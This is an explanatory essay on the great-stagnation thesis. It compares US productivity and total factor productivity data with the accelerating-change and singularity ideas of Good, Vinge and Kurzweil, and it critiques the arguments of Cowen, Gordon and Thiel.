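# The great-stagnation thesis and the idea of accelerating change

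## Productivity growth, accelerating change and the American record

The great-stagnation thesis holds that innovation, and with it productivity growth, has slowed in rich countries since about 1970. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon and the investor Peter Thiel argued for it in the 2010s, mostly from American evidence. Their claim contradicts the older idea of accelerating change, which holds that each technical advance helps produce the next, so progress speeds up over time. Some futurists extend that idea to a singularity, a point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee. Much of the disagreement is about what economists' productivity statistics measure.

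### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. If output grows by 3 percent in a year and hours by 2 percent, labour productivity grows by about 1 percent. Over long periods, its growth largely determines how far average incomes can rise without people working more. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) describes productivity growth as typically the biggest influence on long-run income growth.

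An hour of work can yield more because the worker has more equipment, or because someone has found a better way to use the same equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the better way. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use it as their usual proxy for technical progress. They calculate it by growth accounting, which starts from an equation for output:

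Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours of labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of total costs, in textbook examples about one third. Dividing by hours and turning levels into growth rates gives

growth of output per hour = growth of A + α × growth of capital per hour.

If a bakery makes 100 loaves an hour with one oven and a fixed staff, and α is one third, a second oven multiplies output by the cube root of two, to 126 loaves. A third oven brings the total to 144 and a fourth to 159. Each oven adds less than the one before because the same people have to tend them all. With just one oven, a better method of working that raised TFP (A) by 26 percent would also increase output to 126 loaves. Labour productivity rises by 26 percent whether the owner adds the second oven or adopts the method, but only the method raises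 TFP. The method also remains useful as the bakery adds ovens, and with four it raises output from 159 loaves to 200. Because extra capital brings diminishing returns, economists doubt that it alone can keep incomes growing for long.

Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they measure output, hours and capital, subtract the contributions of hours and capital, and call the remainder total factor productivity (TFP). Any error in measuring capital or hours therefore ends up in TFP, as the Congressional Research Service points out. So do gains from better management, larger scale, and workers moving into more productive industries. TFP also excludes some technical progress. A faster computer raises TFP in the industry that makes it but counts as capital in the firm that buys it. TFP is therefore a loose proxy for A, although no other official statistic is closer.

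Small differences in these growth rates matter because they compound. A quantity that grows by g percent a year doubles in roughly 70/g years. At 1 percent growth, output per hour takes about 70 years to double, which is a lifetime. At 2 percent it takes about 35 years, which is within one working life, and at 3 percent about 23 years.

### The American record to 2019

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published accounts that split labour productivity growth in nonfarm businesses since 1948 into its sources, including a small contribution from changes in workers' skills and experience. All figures are percent a year, and the parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

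| Period | Labour productivity growth | From TFP | From more capital per hour | From workers' skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Labour productivity grew quickly until the early 1970s, then about half as fast for two decades. Growth revived in the mid-1990s. Analysts date the start of the revival anywhere from 1995 to 1997 and its end from 2003 to 2005, which shifts the averages a little. At its peak, in 2002, output per hour rose 4.3 percent. Growth had fallen below its post-war average by 2006, before the financial crisis, and it stayed low apart from a brief jump in 2009 and 2010. It averaged 0.8 percent from 2010 to 2018. For the business cycle from the end of 2007 to the end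 of 2019, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the rate at 1.5 percent, compared with 2.2 percent since 1947.

Gordon's figures, which the newsletter Roots of Progress reproduces, go back further. Output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. It therefore quadrupled in the first period and doubled in the second. If the earlier pace had continued, an hour of American work in 2014 would have produced about two thirds more than it did.

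Total factor productivity (TFP) growth has varied more widely. In Gordon's series, TFP grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.5 percent afterwards, excluding the faster decade from 1994 to 2004. Estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco show the same pattern. Matthes and Seitelman (2020), in *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth*, cite average TFP growth of 2 percent for both 1947–73 and 1996–2004, 0.6 percent between those periods, and 0.4 percent after 2004. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives 0.6 percent for 2007–19. In the bureau's accounts, weaker TFP growth accounts for 65 percent of the slowdown after 2005, and slower growth in capital per hour accounts for nearly all the rest.

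Long spells of fast and slow growth led economists at the San Francisco Fed to fit a regime-switching model, which treats TFP growth as a short-lived fluctuation around one of two averages and infers from the data which average applies in each quarter. The estimated averages are 2.0 and 0.6 percent a year, and a spell lasts about 15 years. The estimates also show how hard it is to recognise a turning point. The probability of a slow regime began to climb in the late 1960s but did not reach 90 percent until around 1980. At the end of 2019 it was about 75 percent, so there was still some chance that a recovery had already begun.

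The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the latest slowdown cost the US a cumulative $10.9 trillion in output from 2005 to 2018, or $95,000 per worker. *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020) estimates that US GDP at the end of 2019 would have been about $4.2 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate.

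### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on acceleration

Among the futurists, the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and held that human survival depended on building it early.

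The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed separately from the argument about intelligence. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so on paper speed becomes infinite within four years. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but the example shows how a mathematical singularity differs from exponential growth, which can continue for ever without reaching infinity.

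The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future stop working. He thought it might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

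Vinge also described how the forecast might fail. If brains were far more powerful than most researchers supposed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. People would then live in what looked like a golden age but was also "an end of progress". The stagnation writers later said they saw something similar.

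The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the broadest claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. In his account, any one method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. As it levels off, a new method takes over and overall progress continues to accelerate. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and so expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives this figure, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth. A smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000 years, a difference that barely affects his argument.

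Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines, from the electromechanical devices of the 1890 census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote the essay. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, as the fifth of these technologies. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to follow. He also plotted curves for computer memory, DNA sequencing, communications and the number of machines on the internet.

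The data came with a simple model, which assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions produce exponential growth. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself increases. The model does not account for discoveries becoming harder to make as the easier ones run out.

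Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the argument to a wide audience and, according to Chalmers, predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers was sceptical of such dates because he thought that software was the main obstacle and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide.

### Computers, technology and living standards

People in this dispute often conflate three claims: that computers improve exponentially, that technology as a whole advances at an accelerating rate, and that living standards rise at an accelerating rate. Kurzweil made all three, and each requires different evidence.

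The evidence up to 2001 for accelerating change in computers was strong, and hardly any stagnation writer disputes it. The evidence for technology as a whole was much weaker. Most of Kurzweil's other curves also came from information technology, and the rest of the case was a timeline from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with shorter and shorter gaps between major steps. But Kurzweil chose the steps, and recent inventions are easier to list than those of the distant past. TFP growth is a check that does not depend on such a list. If technology as a whole were accelerating, one would expect TFP growth to rise from one period to the next, but it was far lower after 2005 than in the 1960s.

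Kurzweil made a prediction about living standards that was specific enough to test. In January 2001, in the middle of the productivity revival, he took the revival as a sign that the economy had reached the steep part of the curve. Labour productivity had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 percent a year after that, and in one quarter of 2000 it grew at 5.3 percent. He predicted that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about every decade. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, growth in business output instead fell by about two fifths, from 3.7 percent a year between 1997 and 2005 to 2.1 percent a year between 2005 and 2018.

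Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality and so overstate inflation by at least one percentage point a year. Adding one point to annual growth in the later period only would still leave it below growth in the earlier period.

Rapid progress in computing can coexist with slow growth overall, because an industry's effect on the total depends on its share of the economy. If computing makes up 5 percent of the economy and its productivity rises by 20 percent a year, it adds one percentage point to national productivity growth. If prices fall so fast that computing shrinks to 1 percent of the economy, the same 20 percent rise adds only 0.2 percentage points.

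## The stagnation economists: Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon

Tyler Cowen of George Mason University set out his version of the great-stagnation thesis in *The Great Stagnation*, a short e-book published in January 2011. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University followed with a working paper in 2012 and *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a history of American living standards, in 2016. Both blamed the slowdown largely on a shortage of important inventions, but they disagreed about whether it would end.

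### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Low-hanging fruit is Cowen's term for gains that a country can collect with little effort, and only once. He argued that Americans had lived off such gains since the seventeenth century. Settlers could take up good land for almost nothing. Powerful technologies, many of which combined efficient machines with fossil fuels, spread to nearly every household. Schools and colleges took in many able people who had had little education and made them far more productive. Cowen thought the country had reached a "technological plateau", and that these gains had been running out for forty years while Americans carried on as if the gains were still there.

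Schooling is the clearest example of the argument. Henderson (2011), an economist who reviewed the book critically, repeats Cowen's figures: 6.4 percent of Americans of the right age finished high school in 1900, 80 percent did in the late 1960s, and about 74 percent did more recently. College attendance rose from 0.25 percent to 40 percent. After rising from 6 to 80 percent, the graduation rate cannot rise another 74 points. Cowen added that the additional students colleges now admit often cannot write a clear sentence or do basic arithmetic, so each further place brings a smaller return.

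Land and schooling explain little of the slowdown after 1973, so most of Cowen's case depends on technology. Cowen says cheap land lasted until the end of the nineteenth century, but American productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970. Mother Jones magazine objected that Europe ran out of land long ago and still grew well, while Brazil had plenty and grew poorly for a long time. Gordon (2016) estimates in *Off Its Pinnacle*, a summary of his book, that rising education added about as much to productivity growth after 1970 as before. An end to that rise would slow future growth, but it cannot have caused a slowdown that began while education was still contributing.

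Cowen (2011) supported this by comparing his grandmother's lifetime with his own in a newspaper column, *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*. He wrote that his grandmother, born in 1905, had seen the arrival of electricity, cars, flush toilets, antibiotics and household appliances, while he, born in 1962, had seen nothing comparable except the personal computer and the smartphone. In the book he wrote that, apart from the internet, material life was not so different from that of 1953. The economist Arnold Kling, in a review for Econlib (2011), replied that a driver whose car broke down in 1953 had no phone, credit card or cash machine, and that doctors then misdiagnosed or mistreated ulcers and high blood pressure. Kling also proposed comparing how hard it would be to train a clerk or factory worker from 1895 to use the technology of 1953 with how hard it would be to train a worker from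 1953 to use the technology of 2011. He guessed that the later training would be at least as hard.

Examples like these can't settle the matter, because each side chooses its own. Cowen replied to Kling in a comment that the income statistics were the most important evidence.

### Median income and the value of public services

Cowen wrote that the median family's income, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose only 22 percent between 1973 and 2004. He calculated that at the earlier pace, the median family would have been earning more than $90,000 by 2011 instead of about $50,000. Growth had also slowed in most other rich countries since the early 1970s, and he took this as a sign of a common cause. That cause could be technology, but it could also be anything else these countries shared, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s.

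Slower innovation explains only part of these income figures. Asymptosis' *It’s Not the Innovation, It’s the Distribution* reproduces a comparison of median family income with GDP per family by the political scientist and sociologist Lane Kenworthy. From 1947 to 1973, GDP per family grew by 2.6 percent a year and median family income by 2.7 percent. From 1973 to 2007, GDP per family grew by 1.7 percent a year and median family income by 0.7 percent. Growth in median family income fell by 2.0 percentage points between the two periods. The slowdown in the whole economy accounts for 0.9 of those points, and the other 1.1 arose because median family income stopped keeping up with GDP per family.

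Kenworthy's numbers also give reason to doubt Cowen's $90,000 figure. He put median family income at $64,000 in 2007 and calculated that it would have been around $90,000 if it had kept pace with GDP per family since the mid-1970s. If it had kept growing at the pre-1973 rate, it would have reached about $125,000. The gap between the actual median and Cowen's figure is thus close to what families lost through a change in distribution, before counting any loss from slower growth. In his review for the Cato Institute, Henderson made the related point that an explanation of slow median growth has to fit the relatively healthy growth of GDP per head over the same years.

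Cowen's partial answer was that the character of innovation had changed. He thought recent ideas tended to benefit relatively few people, whereas electricity and the car had benefited nearly everyone. Kling accepted this for finance, where he thought the banks had kept most of the gains. But the benefits of new technology could have gone to fewer people even if the pace of invention had held steady. The slowdown in total factor productivity (TFP) is better evidence of a plateau, because it does not depend on how the gains are divided among families.

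Cowen also doubted that GDP growth since the 1970s was worth as much as it seemed. Statisticians value most public services at what they cost, since nobody buys them in a market. If a school district hires ten more administrators, GDP rises by the amount of their salaries whether or not the pupils learn more. Cowen had the same doubt about health care and education generally, where subsidies and insurance make prices a weaker guide to what buyers think a service is worth. According to a discussion of the book from FEE, a free-market foundation, he found little improvement since 1980 in government services, education or health care.

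If much of this spending was wasted, true growth was even slower than measured growth. But the lack of a market price does not show whether measured growth is too high or too low. A drug that cures an ulcer, for example, may be worth far more to the patient than it costs. Settling the question would require evidence about results in each sector, such as test scores and survival rates.

### Gordon's three industrial revolutions

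Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, questioned the assumption, common among economists since the 1950s, that growth will continue forever. He combined British figures for 1300 to 1906 with American figures for later years, so that the series followed the country with the highest output per head. Output per head grew by about 0.2 percent a year from 1300 to 1700. It took five centuries to triple, from $1,150 in 1300 to $3,450 in 1800, in 2005 prices. It doubled in the 28 years from 1929 to 1957, and again in the 31 years to 1988.

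He traced this acceleration to clusters of inventions, which he called industrial revolutions:

- Between 1750 and 1830 came the steam engine, cotton-spinning machinery and the first railways.
- Between 1870 and 1900 came electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. The telephone, recorded sound and motion pictures date from the same years.
- From about 1960 came computers, and later the web and mobile phones.

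In each case a few large inventions led to many smaller ones. Electricity made lifts, refrigerators and air conditioning possible, and the engine led to suburbs, supermarkets and the interstate highways. Gordon thought that Americans had exploited most of these possibilities by about 1970, and that productivity growth fell as a result. *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014), a sequel to the 2012 paper, gives growth in output per hour as 2.36 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, 1.38 percent from 1972 to 1996, 2.54 percent from 1996 to 2004 and 1.33 percent from 2004 to 2013. Gordon attributes the 81 years of fast growth up to 1972 to the inventions of 1870–1900, and the eight years from 1996 to computers.

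The 2012 paper expresses the difference in dollars. An hour of American work produced $53.90 in 2012. It would have produced $49.60 if growth had stayed at its 1972–96 rate, so the internet revival added about $4. If growth had stayed at its 1948–72 rate, an hour would have produced $83.20. The revival therefore closed about 13 percent of the gap that the slowdown after 1972 would otherwise have left.

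Gordon's 2016 summary adds evidence that computers had already brought most of the benefits they would bring to business. By 2005, offices had replaced typewriters and paper files with networked computers and flat screens, and office work had changed little since. Retailers had barcode scanners and large stores by the 1990s, and online sales were still only about 6 percent of retail trade. Cash machines and high-volume share trading dated from the 1980s and 1990s. The share of workers employed by firms no more than five years old, which often bring in new methods, fell from 19.2 percent in 1982 to 10.7 percent in 2011.

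The dates fit less well before 1950. Growth in output per head was slow from 1906 to 1928, when electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading fastest through American cities. It then jumped between 1928 and 1950, a period that includes the Depression and the Second World War. Gordon called the slow years a puzzle and suggested that the statistics might be wrong. Delays in learning to use the new machines could also explain the slow growth, but a theory that allows delays of several decades can fit many growth records.

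### Gains that can happen only once

Gordon's central argument is that many of the improvements after 1870 could not be repeated. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. American cities ended this labour by installing pipes and sewers between 1890 and 1930, and a household can gain running water only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the 550 miles an hour of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Heating and air conditioning brought rooms to 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year. The population went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban.

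The 2014 paper states the principle in two rules. A share cannot rise above 100 percent, which limits how many homes can gain electricity or how many farm workers can move to towns, and some quantities, such as infant mortality, cannot fall below zero.

Women's entry into paid work was another gain of this kind. It added hours of work without making each hour more productive. Output per person equals output per hour multiplied by hours per person, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. From 1972 to 1996, output per hour grew by only 1.38 percent a year, but hours per person grew by 0.57 percent, so output per person grew by 1.95 percent, almost as fast as before 1972. For two decades, the extra hours hid much of the productivity slowdown from anyone looking at average living standards. After 1996, hours per person fell, and from 2004 to 2013 output per person grew by just 0.76 percent a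 year.

Gordon liked to ask his audiences to choose between two options. They could keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon, but use nothing invented since. Or they could have everything invented up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but give up running water and indoor toilets and carry their water and waste by hand. Audiences laughed because nearly everyone preferred the first option.

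The preference for plumbing is genuine, but Gordon's thought experiment compares the entire benefit of plumbing with what a single decade added to electronics. American cities took about forty years to install their pipes, and Gordon notes that the Romans had running water. Most people would also give up the web before they gave up bread, but that is little evidence of where the next decade's growth will come from. A fair comparison would be between the decade to 2012 and an average decade before 1970. Productivity figures are better suited to that comparison than the thought experiment is, and they also support Gordon's view.

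### The headwinds calculation

Gordon expected other forces, which he called headwinds, to hold back living standards even if invention continued at its recent pace. The baby-boom generation was retiring, which reduced hours of work per person. Educational attainment was no longer rising as it once had. Inequality sent much of the growth to the richest one percent. Competition from low-wage countries pushed down American pay. Energy taxes and environmental rules would cost money, and households and governments would have to repay debt.

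He subtracted an estimate for each from a past growth rate to forecast growth for the bottom 99 percent of the income distribution. He measured this growth by consumption in the 2012 version and by income after taxes and benefits in the 2014 version. The table shows each subtraction and the remaining rate, in percent a year.

| Step | 2012 paper | 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of output per person | 1.8 (1987–2007) | 2.0 (1891–2007) |
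| Demography | −0.2, leaving 1.6 | −0.3, leaving 1.7 |
| Education | −0.2, leaving 1.4 | −0.2, leaving 1.5 |
| Inequality | −0.5, leaving 0.9 | −0.5, leaving 1.0 |
| Globalisation | −0.2, leaving 0.7 | no estimate |
| Energy and environment | −0.2, leaving 0.5 | no estimate |
| Debt, taxes and benefits | −0.3, leaving 0.2 | −0.2, leaving 0.8 |
| Slower innovation since 1972 | no subtraction | −0.6, leaving 0.2 |

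Gordon's 2012 and 2014 forecasts both put growth at 0.2 percent a year, although their components differ. In 2012 he said that the exact numbers did not matter and that he had picked 0.2 for "shock value", because it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700. He thought any rate below 1 percent would be a historic decline. That paper's subtitle included the words "faltering innovation", which Gordon later called a "self-inflicted wound" because critics took the forecast to depend on a future decline in invention. In the 2014 version he explained more clearly that innovation had already slowed after 1972 and that the forecast assumes only that it will not speed up again.

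The 2016 version, from the book, is the most careful. It starts with the average growth of output per hour in 1970–94 and 2004–15, 1.38 percent a year, and adjusts it downward to estimate growth in the median American's disposable income.

| Measure | Actual growth, 1920–2014 | Subtraction | Forecast, 2015–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.26 | 1.38 − 0.18 for education | 1.20 |
| Output per person | 2.11 | − 0.40 for retirement | 0.80 |
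| Median income per person | 1.82 | − 0.40 for inequality | 0.40 |
| Median disposable income per person | 1.69 | − 0.10 for taxes and benefits | 0.30 |

In 2014 Gordon attributed about two thirds of the coming slowdown to the headwinds. In his 2016 figures, however, about three quarters of it comes from slower productivity growth, and education accounts for only a small part of that. He predicted that median disposable income would grow 1.39 percentage points more slowly than in 1920–2014, and slower growth in output per hour makes up 1.06 of those points. Inequality and taxes add little to the difference because they had already held the median below the average for part of the earlier period.

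The forecast also depends heavily on leaving out 1994–2004, which Gordon excluded because he thought the switch from paper to digital records could happen only once. Including that decade would raise the starting rate from 1.38 to about 1.6 percent. A reader who expects a similar burst every few decades would add about 0.2 points to every line of the forecast.

*Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, objected that repaying public debt is a short- and medium-term matter that has little to do with GDP or productivity growth. That is correct, and Gordon largely agreed. He had written that the later subtractions need not reduce GDP growth at all. They describe how much of that growth most people would receive. The inequality estimate extends a trend from 1975–2014 for another 25 years. Gordon thought that progressive taxes could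 offset some of the inequality, and that more immigration could offset some of the effect of retirement.

### A pause or a return to normal

Cowen expected the plateau to end. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Great Stagnation* (2011), a summary of an interview about the book, he thought growth would improve once new areas of research began to yield high returns. In TED's *The end of our 50-year stagnation* (2021), he argued that this was beginning to happen, with breakthroughs in science and medicine.

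Gordon thought the century of fast growth was the exception. In his 2014 talk *The End of U.S. Economic Growth Has Already Happened*, he described economic history as a "startling round trip", in which growth stayed near zero for thousands of years and began to rise about 200 years ago. The 2012 paper includes a curve, which he labelled a fantasy, showing growth in output per head falling back to 0.2 percent a year by 2100.

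His own numbers support a much milder version. The 0.2 percent for medieval and early modern Britain was growth in output per head, while the 0.2 percent in his forecasts was growth in most Americans' disposable income. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.20 percent a year, a total rise of 35 percent from 2015 to 2040. Productivity rose nowhere near that much in any 25-year period before 1750. The closest precedent is the United States from 1890 to 1920, when output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year. Growth since 1970 has been close to that rate, and there is no reason in the figures to expect it to fall much further.

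The fact that past gains can't be repeated doesn't show that few gains remain. The gains from every great invention eventually run out. Gordon describes the telegraph of 1844 as by far the largest increase in the speed of communication in history, and that too could happen only once. The telephone, radio and television all came after 1870, when an observer might have concluded that the big gains in communication were over. If large inventions arrive in clusters, with long periods of use between them, then slow growth after 1970 is what we would see during one of Cowen's pauses.

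Gordon's case also depends on the premise that the most important human needs are few and that the inventions of 1870–1900 met most of them. This premise has some support. Since 1970, he argues, progress has concentrated on entertainment, communication and information, and has slowed in food, clothing, housing, transport and health. But several of these needs are still far from fully met. He expected a growing number of old people to live with dementia, and a cure would change more lives than a new telephone. By his own classification, 22 percent of American jobs were still unpleasant in 2010. Airliners stopped getting faster because fuel is expensive, and a cheaper way of flying fast would remove that obstacle. The argument from one-time gains establishes that finishing the work of 1870–1900 can no longer drive growth, but not whether anything as broad will replace it.

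### Forecasting from known technologies

Many critics told Gordon that nobody can foresee inventions. The 2012 paper itself recalls Western Union's dismissal of the telephone in 1876, along with the belief, common in the late 1940s, that every family would soon own a vertical take-off aircraft. In 2014 he replied that people had often predicted technology well, 50 or even 100 years ahead:

- In 1863 Jules Verne imagined the Paris of 1960 with elevated rapid transit, cars with gas combustion engines and street lights on underground wires.
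- By 1875 Edison, Bell and Benz were writing in their diaries about electric light, the telephone and the engine as things they had nearly achieved.
- In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted air conditioning, ready-cooked meals, photographs sent by telegraph and cars cheaper than horses.
- In 1939 the New York World's Fair showed television, motorways and the kitchen appliances of the 1950s.
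- In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener foresaw machines that would make routine factory workers not worth hiring.

Gordon reasoned that if good observers could list the great inventions in advance, the list circulating in 2014 should be a fair guide to the next few decades. It contained medical advances, small robots and artificial intelligence, 3-D printing, big data and driverless cars. He judged all of them minor compared with the inventions an observer in 1875 could have listed.

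Gordon's historical examples are predictions that came true, but he picked them knowing how things turned out. The *Ladies' Home Journal* also predicted strawberries the size of baseballs, and a reader in 1900 had no way to tell which forecasts to trust. A proper test would count the failures in a whole set of old predictions, as well as the important inventions that nobody predicted. His argument depends on the second count, because it requires that the list of predicted inventions omits nothing large. He concedes that the exhibitors of 1939 did not foresee the computer, which then produced the only revival in American productivity growth between 1972 and 2014. Wiener foresaw it ten years later, but electronic computers already existed by then. Even a complete list would not give a growth rate, since Verne could describe the car without knowing that it would reach nearly every American household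 by 1929.

Gordon's numerical forecast doesn't depend on the list. It starts from the average growth of output per hour after 1970, excluding the internet decade, and adjusts it for education. He projected growth of 1.20 percent a year for the period to 2040. Growth in the years around the forecast's publication was even slower, at 0.97 percent a year from 2006 to 2016 according to Gordon (2018).

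## Peter Thiel and the stagnation argument inside the singularity movement

Gordon assumes in his forecast that growth will continue much as it has since 1970. The investor Peter Thiel agreed that progress had slowed, but thought people had caused the slowdown and could end it. Thiel co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He also helped found the singularity movement's main conference, so believers in accelerating change heard the stagnation argument from a member of their own movement.

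In his October 2011 National Review essay *The End of the Future*, Thiel argued that technology had fallen far short of the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s. His colleague Bruce Gibney had made a similar case a few months earlier in *What happened to the future?*, a manifesto for Thiel's venture-capital firm, Founders Fund. The firm's slogan, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", refers to Twitter's original limit on message length.

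### Progress in bits and in atoms

Thiel often says that innovation has been fast in the world of bits and slow in the world of atoms. By 2011 a mobile phone had more computing power than the whole Apollo programme in 1969. For the slow side, the essay and a collection of Thiel's statements that Ngo and Nixon compiled give examples from several fields:

- Travel became faster for centuries, from sailing ships to railways, cars and jets. It then became slower when airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003.
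- Oil cost more in 2011, after inflation, than in the crisis of 1979–80. Nuclear power had not delivered the cheap electricity that its supporters promised in 1954, and clean energy was still expensive.
- Grain yields rose by 126 percent from 1950 to 1980 but by only 47 percent in the next three decades.
- In 1970 Congress promised victory over cancer within six years. American men's life expectancy rose from 67.1 years in 1970 to 71.8 in 1990 and 75.6 in 2010.

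Gibney added that it cost about $19,000 to put a kilogram into orbit, a price that had hardly changed since the 1960s.

The energy and space examples are the strongest, because costs in those fields had not fallen for decades. The medical figures show only a mild slowdown, from a gain of 4.7 years in the first two decades to 3.8 in the next two. Growth in grain yields fell by about half, from 2.8 to 1.3 percent a year. But at those rates, a field that yielded 100 units in 1950 would have yielded 226 in 1980 and 332 by about 2010, so the second gain was still more than four fifths as large as the first. Few people ever flew on Concorde, so most passengers' top speed stopped rising with the Boeing 707 in 1958. American productivity then grew quickly for another 15 years, though jets were still spreading for much of that time. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Econlib quotes, doubted that people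 wanted flying cars, since they would offer little freedom in a city and nobody had built them for the countryside, where they might be useful.

### Wages as evidence about technology

Thiel knew that examples alone could not settle the question, so he turned to incomes. *Whither Hence?* (Pollack, 2011) reproduces a passage in which he reasoned that real technical progress should make people more prosperous, so if prosperity had hardly risen, perhaps technology had hardly advanced. He called the stagnation of real wages and incomes since 1973 the most important economic development of recent times.

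By Thiel's figures, median income had risen 10 percent since 1973 and mean income had risen 29 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year. Health insurance and other benefits added 0.2 percentage points a year. Thiel suspected that the government had understated inflation, and he pointed out that if it had done so by 0.9 percentage points a year, average pay and benefits had not grown at all. Kurzweil thought that the government had overstated inflation by at least that much. With his correction, Thiel's figures would give growth of about 1.9 percent a year.

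In debates Thiel made a starker comparison, saying that wages rose sixfold between 1932 and 1972 and that the median wage had since stood still. In *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, Wang quotes a version from another talk, in which average incomes rose by 350 percent from 1932 to 1972 and by 22 percent in the next 40 years. Both versions start in the depths of the Depression, when incomes were unusually low. Gordon puts growth in output per hour at 2.82 percent a year for 1920–70, a rate that would triple output per hour over 40 years.

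Thiel conceded that other factors could offset technology's effect on incomes. One is distribution, which by Kenworthy's figures accounts for more than half of the slowdown in median family income. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* recommended total factor productivity (TFP) as a better measure and cited estimates that TFP growth fell by about half after the 1960s. These estimates support Thiel's claim of a slowdown, but not his view that almost nothing improved for four decades.

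Thiel also had a theory of why fast computers had not made people richer. He wrote that, to a first approximation, progress in computers and failure in energy had cancelled each other out. If so, the gains from computers should have become visible when energy got cheaper. Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to about $50 in early 2015, but American productivity growth averaged only 0.8 percent a year from 2010 to 2018, so it could have improved only modestly after the price fell.

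### Regulation, specialisation and lost ambition

Thiel preferred to establish the slowdown before discussing its causes, because he thought that questions about causes quickly became ideological. When pressed, he argued as a libertarian that governments had in effect outlawed innovation in physical things. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, a 2015 interview with Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said that starting a software company might cost $100,000, while getting a drug past the Food and Drug Administration might cost a billion dollars. He asked listeners to imagine that video games needed clinical trials to prove that they did not damage the brain.

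Regulation fits the contrast between bits and atoms well. It also fits the timing, since much American environmental and safety law dates from around 1970, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. But Concorde was allowed to cross the Atlantic, and did so until 2003, yet it never came into wide use because it burned so much fuel per passenger. Drug trials would also be expensive under any rules, since a company has to find out whether its drug works. Thiel allowed for other causes in the essay, suggesting that the shortage of new drugs might come from the FDA, from poor scientists, or from the "incredible complexity of human biology".

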